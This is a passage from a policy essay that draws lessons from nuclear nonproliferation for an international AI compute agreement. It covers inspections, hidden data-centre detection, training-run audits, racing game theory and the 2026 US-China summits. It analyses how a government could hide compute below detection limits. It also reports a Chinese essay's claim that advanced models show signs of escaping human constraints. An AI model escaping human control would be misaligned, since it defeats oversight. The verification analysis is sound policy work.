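Viet called the failure "disastrous for this regime". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also wanted members to take it very seriously, but noted that their legal obligations remain. A failed conference is bad for morale, but no new country has acquired nuclear weapons since the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed. The next conference is in 2031, so the damage may take years to show.

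New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026. This is a different kind of setback because it makes vertical proliferation easier but doesn't add to the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026) attributes the failure to extend the treaty to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Russia offered to respect the old limits for another year, and at the review conference Russia and China urged the United States to consider the offer. France also plans to enlarge its arsenal.

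Growing arsenals could eventually persuade other countries to arm, but the connection has been weaker than the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation expected. In 1965 the committee, which advised President Johnson, thought other countries were unlikely to go without nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers' arms race continued. The race continued, and the world's total number of warheads did not peak until the mid-1980s, by which time new weapons programmes had become rarer. Resentment over slow disarmament makes review conferences fail, but it has rarely led a government to build a bomb.

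Doubts about American protection are more worrying. In an August 2026 Gallup Korea poll, 65 percent of South Koreans said their country should have its own nuclear weapons, and 30 percent disagreed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026), a digest of press reports, notes that the poll followed Trump's sudden order to cut joint military exercises. But South Korean polls have found similar majorities for over a decade, and no government there has acted on them. During that time the American guarantee has become less certain, while the treaty's text hasn't changed. If South Korea decided to build a bomb, that would be the clearest sign that the guarantee had mattered more than the treaty.

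An American nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, which went to Congress in August, could let the kingdom enrich its own reactor fuel, according to the same digest. W.J. Hennigan of the New York Times expects the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Turkey to demand similar terms. The NPT allows safeguarded enrichment, so the main obstacle to enrichment has been the reluctance of suppliers, above all the United States.

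### How much credit does the text deserve?

The wider regime deserves most of the credit for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, although nobody can reliably measure its share. Without the treaty, alliances and American pressure would probably still have kept West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from getting the bomb, and Moscow would still have forbidden it to Poland. These countries were among those best able to build one. Sweden is harder to judge because it had no formal protector and was seriously debating whether to build the bomb. The prospect of a treaty may have helped opponents win that debate.

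The treaty would have achieved much less without the rest of the regime. Taiwan, Libya and Iraq all pursued nuclear weapons while they were members, and foreign pressure or war, along with their own technical failures, stopped them.

But the treaty can't be separated completely from the rest of the regime, because it made the other measures easier to organise. It gave exporters a common idea of what they were trying to prevent, and American sanctions law borrows its definition of a nuclear-weapon state. It also gave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a recognised status, as non-nuclear-weapon states, to accept when they gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Without the treaty, each case would have required a separate argument about who was entitled to a bomb, and Washington and Moscow would often have seemed to be bullying other countries without a rule to justify it.

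The nuclear record therefore supports an agreement to limit the spread of AI better than it supports copying the NPT's articles. Most of the countries that could most easily have built a bomb could rely on a powerful ally's weapons instead. For AI, the equivalent would be access to another country's most advanced systems that a government trusted enough to base its defence on, and an API doesn't provide that.

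## Could inspectors check an AI agreement?

Most members of the NPT let inspectors check whether they are keeping their promises. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids every member to make biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and ratified it in 1975. By then the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons.

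In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and they could hide the real cause because no foreign government had the right to inspect the site. The truth came out largely through defectors such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and described the Soviet biological weapons programme after fleeing to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Without inspections, honest governments also couldn't prove that they were complying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites in 1991.

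Inspecting for biological weapons would have been difficult, since a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. Anyone designing inspections for data centres also faces the problems of catching cheats and protecting company secrets.

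### How nuclear inspectors keep count

The IAEA's safeguards are the obvious model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how they work. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI.

Each NPT member without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Its government declares where its nuclear material is and makes plant operators keep accounts of all deliveries, shipments and the stock in each part of the plant. Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because they can disprove detailed claims more easily than vague ones.

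Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also check the building against its floor plan so they know how someone could carry material out. Where material sits untouched for months, they install cameras and close the containers with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. If a seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again.

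Inspectors aim to notice if one "significant quantity" goes missing, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* points out that these quantities aren't the smallest amounts that can explode, because they allow for material lost in processing. Critics cited by Baker think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

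Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they rely on sampling. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A government that wanted 8 kilograms could empty four cans or take 80 grams from each of 100. An empty can is easy to recognise, but inspectors would have to check 87 cans to have a 90 percent chance of finding one. Detecting a can that is 80 grams short takes a precise instrument, but half the cans are short, so measuring four at random gives a 94 percent chance. Inspectors therefore check many cans roughly and a few carefully. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

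Inspectors also have to detect missing material before the government can build a bomb with it. The IAEA estimates how long that would take and bases the timing of its visits on the estimate. It visits about every month for separated plutonium, every three months for spent fuel and every year for low-enriched uranium. An advisory group proposed these goals as provisional guidelines in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, and they later became part of the IAEA's standard glossary. Critics say that modern centrifuges enrich uranium too fast for the longer intervals.

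If the figures for a country's nuclear material don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, counts again or requests special access. It can report the country to the UN Security Council without proving that anyone is building a bomb, because the country has to let inspectors confirm that its material is in peaceful use. Verification is cheap by the AI industry's standards. The agency's 2022 budget for it was about $150 million, roughly the price of 5,000 H100 chips.

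### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under these safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead.

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and routinely passed its inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Part of the programme enriched uranium with huge magnets, a method that the United States had dropped in the 1940s and that Western analysts weren't looking for.

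The IAEA had concentrated on declared material at declared sites. It had some legal powers to look further but wasn't using them. The diplomats who negotiated the system around 1970 had expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and they doubted that governments would let inspectors roam. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret sites that ordinary safeguards failed to detect.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement, the Model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere else. They wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up uranium particles, which can remain after the equipment is gone. They found such particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. Inspectors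 still depend on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

The stronger system has had no known major failure, but Baker also calls it nearly untested, because no country is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while subject to it. At the end of 2022, the IAEA was satisfied that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of the 134 countries with an Additional Protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). It was still evaluating the other 60, which doesn't imply suspicion, since showing that a country has no secret plant can take years.

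Nuclear Engineering International reports that the five recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw material from the system. The record of nuclear inspections therefore offers little evidence of how well inspections would work in the United States or China.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors checking an AI agreement would have to track new chips, find existing ones, and make sure that nobody uses a monitored chip for forbidden work. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, finding hidden chips will become impossible before the other two tasks do. Tracking new chips is easier because few factories make them.

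Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. A nuclear inspector who could not account for 5 percent of a country's plutonium would raise the alarm. Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only very large ones, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

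Large data centres are hard to disguise because they give off so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few ordinary buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so the site stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in such images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

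Smaller sites look ordinary. A thousand H100s need the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also ambiguous. A steady load of 10 megawatts could be a data centre, a paper mill or a bitcoin mine, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as a site with a hundred chips.

A government could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government works hard to conceal them, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Their figures are based on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

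### How much a hidden site could do

A hidden site matters only if its chips can do something dangerous before anyone finds them. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average 40 percent of that rate. Sixteen chips, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone own without registering them, would then perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the draft's ban begins. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic and 50 percent use.

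The same calculation for larger sites shows how much depends on where negotiators set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, one by Aguirre and one by Miotti and colleagues, that would ban only training runs that use more than 10²⁷ operations.

| Hidden H100s | What the site looks like | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two servers in a room | 5 years | 5,000 years |
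| 100 | A shipping container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | A building with a supermarket's cooling | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with very large cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A major industrial site | 7 hours | 10 months |

Inspectors checking a limit of 10²⁷ could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips, which they have a good chance of finding. A limit of 10²⁴ would also require them to find sites that look like supermarkets. The higher limit is easier to check partly because it forbids much less.

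The lower limit also makes timely detection much harder than it is for nuclear material. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, while the MIRI draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself. Monthly visits are frequent enough for plutonium but would be too infrequent here, so inspectors would need to find the site before it started work.

Better training methods shorten all these times. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The 16 chips could then match today's 10²⁴-operation model in 20 months if training started a year from now, in less than seven months if it started in two years, in about ten weeks if it started in three, and in about a week if it started in five. A cheat who waited a year and a half before training would finish about two and a half years from now, half the time it would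 take if they started today.

The threefold figure is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The likely range was five to 14 months, so the computing needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 a year. After three years, the 16 chips would need ten months at the slow end of that range and 12 days at the fast end.

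Progress may also be less steady than an average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It also finds much smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones. A cheat with a few chips might therefore benefit less than the calculation implies, though the small runs in these experiments were far below the scale of a serious violation. But if progress is uneven, one new design could make inspectors' limits obsolete with little warning.

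### Auditing a training run

Inspectors can swab surfaces for uranium particles, but swabbing a chip can't show what it has computed. Auditors of an AI agreement need records that the chip's owner can't easily fake.

One method is to repeat part of the training run. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals during the run and records which data it used between them. An auditor picks one of these intervals at random, reruns it on trusted chips and checks that it produces the same weights. As with the cans of plutonium, a small random sample can expose widespread cheating.

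A developer could still carry out the training as declared and use spare chips for something else. Auditors therefore need to compare the declared work with the site's total capacity, for example by measuring its power use. These measurements have to be accurate, because if they could be wrong by 10 percent, a developer could hide the work of 1,000 chips at a site with 10,000, enough for 10²⁴ operations in a month.

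Auditors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre, to stop a secretly trained model from being sent out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data cable that connects the centre to the outside world. Each tap would record a short mathematical fingerprint of the traffic, which nobody could use to reconstruct the contents. An auditor could later demand the original data, and any alteration would show because the data would no longer match its fingerprint. A secure facility would check the data without revealing it to the auditor. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

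The chips could also keep logs of their own activity. Many already have security features that protect customers who share a cloud service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between those features and ones that could withstand a hostile government with physical access to the chip.

In a later report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six mostly independent ways to check compliance: features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so a country that cheated would have to evade all six. For now, determined governments could probably get round the first three, which are technical. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner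 than the technical ones.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable way to predict whether an AI system will cause harm. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting computing instead of abilities, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a developer's compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule prevents the danger.

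### Watching people as well as chips

Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Larger experiments would be easier to notice, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a few chips fail at scale.

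Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, from interviews and search warrants to sting operations that offer researchers fake jobs on secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. The US financial regulator already gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Full-time auditors could work inside the leading AI companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

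An AI agreement shouldn't rely too heavily on whistleblowers. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, employed tens of thousands of people, and it took about 15 years for one with detailed knowledge to reach the West. There may be fewer leading AI researchers, in the thousands or tens of thousands, and those in America change jobs often and talk freely. But a secret military project would be much more like Biopreparat.

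Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, since most people and investors obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research soon. Inspectors could watch those systems closely with fewer privacy objections, but the systems are easy to copy and hard to find. A secret project would also need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

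### Inspectors in a rival's data centre

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets applies to nearly all these methods. Satellite images reveal few secrets but can miss a small site. An auditor who reads a company's code and logs would miss much less, but could learn methods that would save a rival months of work.

Nuclear negotiators found ways to ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Baker describes how American and Russian hosts opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Under earlier treaties, teams of 30 lived beside a few of each other's missile factories. They did not enter the factories, but checked anything that came out and was large enough to hold a banned missile. In 1998 the IAEA reported that nobody had shown a single leak of its inspectors' confidential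 information.

The network taps and secure facilities that engineers propose for AI would serve the same purpose as the soft covers, but they aren't ready. Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments needn't wait for them. Their essay, published in AI Frontiers, proposes that the US and China put inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of chip activity, question employees and walk around the data centres. Much of this would be simple to arrange, because the companies already monitor their staff and computers closely.

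Choussat and Khoja accept that inspections would expose trade secrets, but they think rivals can already steal most of them. Researchers move between companies, spies can bribe or threaten employees, and hackers can break in. Inspections would therefore do less additional harm, but they would still do some, because a spy has to find something valuable and get it out, whereas an inspector with access to everything could choose what to look for. American companies that believed they were ahead would have more to lose than Chinese ones.

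The proposal is also much better suited to companies than to intelligence agencies. The records of a data centre used for spying could reveal whose messages an agency had intercepted and how. Neither the United States nor China is likely to show a rival such records, even if it believes that advanced AI is very dangerous. But if the agreement exempted these sites, a government could hide a forbidden project in one of them.

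Inspectors could check some things from outside. They could measure the electricity a secret site used and count the chips going in, as the teams at the missile factories counted the missiles coming out. They might also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model requires much less exchange, so slower connections could let an agency use AI but make it hard to train large models. The agency would have to let someone verify the wiring, but it would not have to let them read its files.

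Another option is to exempt a small number of chips, but whether this would work again depends on the limit. An agency with 1,000 unchecked H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month but would need 80 years to reach 10²⁷. Negotiators could probably accept that exemption under the higher limit, but it would defeat an agreement that used the lower one.

The superpowers insisted on exceptions too. The START I treaty of 1991 let either side suspend nearly all inspections in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces. Neither side could have built thousands of new missiles during a pause of a few days, but a large data centre could train a model above the MIRI limit in that time.

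In 2023, Baker cautiously concluded that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking large training runs would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation means developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later. The best nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to every declared nuclear site, and only then started looking seriously for hidden ones.

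AI companies might now accept a trial. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading companies called for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Fortune (2026) reports that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed checks that hold every company to the same rules. But the IAEA took more than thirty years to get from inspecting research reactors to the Additional Protocol, and AI inspectors wouldn't have that long. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, within two years a cheat could use about 1,100 chips for training that takes 10,000 today. A site of that size is already too small for satellites to find reliably.

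## Would the leading powers bind themselves?

An AI agreement without the United States or China would achieve little, however good its inspectors were. The NPT's history supports critics of the nuclear comparison on this point, since the treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

### How the superpowers policed everyone else

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two rival accounts of the NPT, one as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on weaker countries and the other as a grand bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. In the paper's mathematical model, the regime needs both coercion and willing compliance. A few governments want the bomb whatever others do, so somebody has to coerce them. The superpowers can manage that only if most other governments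 comply willingly, which they do because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers.

The superpowers also have to act together. If Washington alone got tough with countries that wanted a bomb, it would carry the whole burden and Moscow could take advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes hid it, and put other countries at a disadvantage. Until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's account, they changed their minds after nuclear-armed allies such as France and China became harder to manage.

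The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that last step. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, he argues that the superpowers changed course mainly because each had become able to destroy the other. Sharing weapons with allies had been tolerable, but it became reckless once the Soviet Union could strike the United States. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat who thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could start a third world war. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, also think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

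On either account, the superpowers signed because the treaty served them. The United States did abandon its plan for a jointly owned, nuclear-armed NATO fleet, and both superpowers lost the option of giving nuclear weapons to their allies. But these were much smaller sacrifices than limiting their own arsenals would have been.

Washington and Beijing could collude over AI in the same way, by keeping the best model weights to themselves and putting pressure on anyone who tried to catch up. That would suit a limited-spread agreement but do nothing for a universal ban. Collusion might also be harder to arrange than in the 1960s. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, and Petrovics (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, finds that superpower cooperation against nuclear proliferation has faltered.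 Washington would also have to apply most of the pressure, because most of the countries best placed to follow the leaders in AI, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, are American allies.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the bomb, on conditions. The offer began with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. Under its plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make fissile material, leaving individual countries with only harmless work, such as small research reactors. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would be warned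 and would still have plants on theirs.

The report relied more on openness and early warning than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, wanted penalties. Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment how Baruch told the UN's new atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946 that "we are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Under his version, violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the control system was working.

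Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, and controls would come later. The United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory to foreign surveyors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans stayed armed. *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the American side of the deal a "pinky promise". Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check anything. In December the UN commission backed a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and could veto it in the Security Council.

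Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Some of the plan's supporters were cautious or cynical. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch spoke, the American government had given up whatever hope it had. Seventeen days after the speech, it tested an atomic bomb at Bikini. Stalin had agreed to the UN commission in December 1945, but Soviet scientists had been working faster on their own bomb since Hiroshima.

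This is bad news for anyone proposing a ban on superintelligence, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case, which one large shock might have changed. They would rather learn from how people reasoned at the time. Influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly, which few theories of power politics would have predicted.

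Some of the differences they list between 1946 and the present favour an AI agreement. The Soviet and American economic systems were incompatible, and the two governments knew much less about each other than the American and Chinese governments do now. Other differences make one harder to reach. Everyone in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas the danger of an AI accident can seem theoretical or even fantastic. Giving up a lead of some months in AI may be easier for the United States than giving up its monopoly on the bomb would have been. Nobody would have to disarm first, but the United States would still be stopping while it was ahead.

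### Limits the superpowers accepted

Washington and Moscow did not limit their long-range weapons until 1972. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of the earlier failure, came out that year with a foreword recommending it to negotiators preparing for the next round of talks.

In the following decades, great powers did bind themselves by treaty. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two areas, later cut to one, and so to leave most of its people exposed to the other's missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union, which had more of them, destroyed 1,846, and the United States destroyed 846. *Cold War to Code War*, from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, cites the American–Soviet talks of the 1970s as a sign that even bitter rivals can cooperate when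 survival is at stake.

The superpowers did limit their own arsenals, but they had stopped needing most of what they gave up. The 1972 agreements came 23 years after the first Soviet test, when the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and little use for more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having. If there is none, the arms treaties are a weak precedent. The last of those treaties has also expired, so today's leaders have less practice at accepting such limits than their predecessors did.

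### Two tables

Game theory can show what would have to change. Suppose two governments, A and B, each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. On a scale from 0 to 100, winning the race is worth 100 to each government and seeing the rival win is worth 20. If both hold back, each gets 70. If the race ends in a disaster that destroys everyone, each gets 0. If both race and avoid disaster, they have equal chances of winning, so each can expect 60.

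In the first table, any race has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. Each cell gives A's expected score, then B's.

| 10 percent risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 70, 70 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, racing gets A 90 instead of 70, and if B races, it gets A 54 instead of 18. B is in the same position, so both race and get 54 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain 20 points by breaking it while the other kept it.

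The second table differs only in the risk, which is now 90 percent.

| 90 percent risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 70, 70 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

If A expects B to hold back, A should now do the same, since racing would cut its score from 70 to 10. Racing is better only if A expects B to race, and then by 6 to 2, because someone might survive and win. Restraint therefore holds if each trusts the other even a little. A should hold back if it sees more than about a 6 percent chance that B will. If the risk of disaster were 50 percent, A would need to think B more likely than not to hold back. If the risk were below 30 percent, no amount of trust would be enough, because racing would be better even against a rival certain to hold back.

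The numbers are invented, and other reasonable ones give different thresholds. The score for disaster matters most. A score of 0 makes the end of humanity only 20 points worse than losing to a rival, which few people would defend. If a leader scored it at −900 instead, any risk above 3 percent would make restraint the better reply to restraint. Two leaders could therefore both accept that the risk is 10 percent and still disagree about which table describes their situation.

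The incentive to race also depends on how much better winning is than losing. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that advanced AI would let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a first strike. Without that ability, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade such a rival. If he is right, winning is worth less than people think and losing is less terrible. If winning scores 80 and losing 60, with disaster back at 0 and the risk at 10 percent, the gain from racing alone falls from 20 points to 2. An agreement with fairly modest penalties could offset a gain that small.

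Suppose that A and B are no longer equally likely to win, and that A is ahead and would win four races in five. With the original scores and a 10 percent risk, A can expect about 76 from a race and B about 32. A therefore prefers an open race to an agreement, which would give it only 70 even if both sides kept it perfectly. B would much rather have the agreement. The front-runner will say it doesn't need a treaty and the laggard will call for cooperation, which is roughly how Washington and Beijing have behaved.

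### Which table do leaders believe in?

Much of the dispute over whether great powers would sign depends on what their leaders believe about AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a false belief can be as dangerous as a true one, because a government that thinks its rival is about to get an unbeatable weapon may attack first even if no such weapon is possible. He advises the United States not to exaggerate what AI could do in war. But he admits that Washington has fairly little influence on these beliefs compared with companies, which have good reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

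Eoin McNamara writes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that leaders of great powers often treat AI progress as an arms race in which whoever lags will lose standing. American policy has mostly followed this view. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. Trump's language has varied since then. In September 2026 he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China.

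China has sounded more willing. In July 2025 its premier presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international body, and Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a country that is behind would want restraint under either table. An agreement that froze the most advanced AI would remove much of the American advantage without hurting China much.

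A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is more informative. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay was also aimed at a domestic audience. But it is only one essay, and Chinese companies have continued to release stronger models.

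Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also write in the collection, reject the first table for a different reason. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, and any leader to be unsure how far ahead it is or for how long. No power could then count on a decisive win. That would weaken the case for racing even for people who don't believe AI could cause extinction, so the argument may be easier to make in Washington.

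### Three summits and a channel

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the second meeting, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

In Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts she cited thought such working-level steps mattered. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing kept to "AI", as the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. "Super Intelligence"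 is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the name does not mean that the talks are specifically about superintelligence. Trump also said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the governments have said little about how it would work. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary mentioned neither.

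Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons (Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025)).

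China's account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but not the military agreement. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's uses the phrase quoted in the title of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) or mentions a session of the promised dialogue.

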